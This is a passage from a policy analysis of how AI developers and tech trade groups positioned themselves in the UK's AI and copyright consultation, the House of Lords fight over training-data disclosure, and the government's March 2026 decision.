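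| Google | Option 3, with weaker transparency rules and an added exception for commercial research | Against "excessive" requirements | Voluntary measures |
| Microsoft | A broad commercial exception, with opt-outs through industry standards | A general description, with no list of sources | Open to legislation that allows for differences between media |
| techUK | Supports the opt-out | Proportionate rules; opposed the Lords' amendments | No clear position in its letters on the amendments |

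### Why Google accepted an opt-out

OpenAI and Google disagreed about the opt-out, although both thought option 2 would do the most for AI development. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI argued that if most copyright owners opted out, only the wealthiest companies with the most data could train advanced models. It called itself a "medium-sized challenger" and pointed out that the largest technology companies also own copyrights, for example in video games and television.

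Google (2025) argued in its response to the consultation that opt-outs already worked. Websites can use a standard file called robots.txt to refuse particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Google cited research by the Reuters Institute at Oxford that found about half of news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler and nearly a quarter blocked Google's.

An opt-out with legal force would therefore have taken about twice as many news sites from OpenAI as from Google. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Google had another reason to compromise, since its search engine depends on publishers. It described the opt-out as giving copyright owners choice and control.

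Like OpenAI, Anthropic supported option 2, a broad copyright exception. It told the government that this option would provide legal certainty and improve AI safety. Anthropic has often accepted more safety regulation than its competitors, so its agreement with them here suggests that copyright is a different kind of issue. The exception would have protected every developer from the same lawsuits.

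### Labels or training data?

The companies were more open to labeling AI-generated content than to disclosing training data. OpenAI itself proposed a labeling rule under which content would show whether AI had made it and whose technology was involved. But it warned that detailed reports on training data could expose trade secrets and affect national security. It also wrote that copyright owners wanted the EU's disclosure rules mainly to "increase licensing leverage and initiate litigation". This is unusually direct evidence that developers worry more about how others will use a training-data summary than about the cost of writing one.

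Google also objected that developers often cannot tell who owns the works they copied, because countries do not require authors to register them, and that disclosing details of the data could help someone attack the model. It added that courts can already order disclosure in individual cases while protecting trade secrets. Microsoft argued in its *written evidence (AIC0012)* that infringement depends on whether an output resembles a protected work, so a list of sources would not settle whether infringement occurred.

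Smaller companies had a better case on cost. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said that listing individual works would require checking by hand and would drive newcomers out. Hugging Face answered that documentation is not an undue burden with the right tools, and that well-documented datasets are also the most downloaded. But Hugging Face was talking about describing a dataset, which is cheap, while the Startup Coalition was objecting to listing every work in it, which could be very expensive.

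Industry support for labels also had limits. Google preferred voluntary measures and warned that labelling some content could make people trust unlabelled fakes. Adobe wanted automatic labels for wholly AI-generated content, but wanted people who only edit with AI to choose whether to label their work. Microsoft noted that software code cannot reliably carry a lasting mark. OpenAI told the government that it had found no provenance method that worked for text, yet in 2026 it backed an EU code that requires watermarks in longer texts.

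Of the three developers in the table, only OpenAI proposed a legal duty to label, but it asked the UK not to write its own standard. It also asked that any British rule on training data match the EU's. OpenAI warned that if the UK demanded more sensitive information than other countries, developers would probably "deprioritize the market".

### The fight in the House of Lords

While officials were still reading the responses, members of the House of Lords tried to amend a data bill to make AI developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, led the effort. The Lords backed one version of her amendments by 272 votes to 125 on May 12, 2025. The government used its Commons majority to remove it, and the Lords voted for new versions several more times.

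techUK wrote to the technology department supporting the opt-out and objecting that the amendments bypassed the consultation. techUK (2025) called the data bill "the wrong legislative vehicle" for the issue. techUK also urged Parliament to give the government time to work out a balanced solution.

The procedural argument had some merit, since the government had consulted the public on transparency and had not yet responded. It also suited developers, because delay left them with no transparency duty. Ministers made the same argument, but they had started the consultation and had their own reason to defend it, so their agreement does not show that techUK persuaded them.

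The Lords gave way in June. The final Data (Use and Access) Act contains no disclosure duty, but it required the government to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by March 18, 2026, according to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Fairhurst's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (2026) describes the report as part of a compromise.

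Google and OpenAI declined to send anyone to a public joint session of two Commons committees in February 2025, so Chi Onwurah, one of the chairs, wrote to ask for their positions (Mann, 2025, *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright*). When the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee took evidence that December, trade associations appeared instead, including techUK and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

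### What the government decided

In its March 2026 report, the UK Government gave neither side what it wanted. It dropped its preferred opt-out exception, which most respondents had rejected, and declined to adopt the broad one. It also imposed no duty to disclose training data, although more than 90% of respondents to that question had supported disclosure. For both disclosure and labels, it proposed to develop good practice with industry and monitor what other countries did. techUK's *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright* concluded that ministers had "effectively parked" the question of data mining.

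British startups had the most to gain from a copyright exception for AI training, and American developers needed it less. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI infringed copyright by bringing a model trained abroad into the UK. That judgment is under appeal, and the government decided not to change the law in the meantime. A company can therefore train a model in the United States and sell it in Britain, while a British startup that trains at home still needs licenses.

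One reason the government gave for not extending British copyright law to AI training done abroad was access to models. It feared that some developers would withdraw, delay their models or restrict features. Reynolds expressed a similar fear about a safety law nine months later. Google had made the same argument about copyright in its response, but it also noted that the government's consultation paper had already raised the risk. Ministers therefore did not need companies to give them the idea, which weakens any claim of regulatory capture.

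The government has gone slightly further on labelling than on disclosure. It announced a taskforce on AI labelling and a review of the tools that let creators control their works online, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. Neither step creates a legal duty. Many developers already mark their output in Britain, voluntarily or because other countries require it, so a British labelling law would change little for them.
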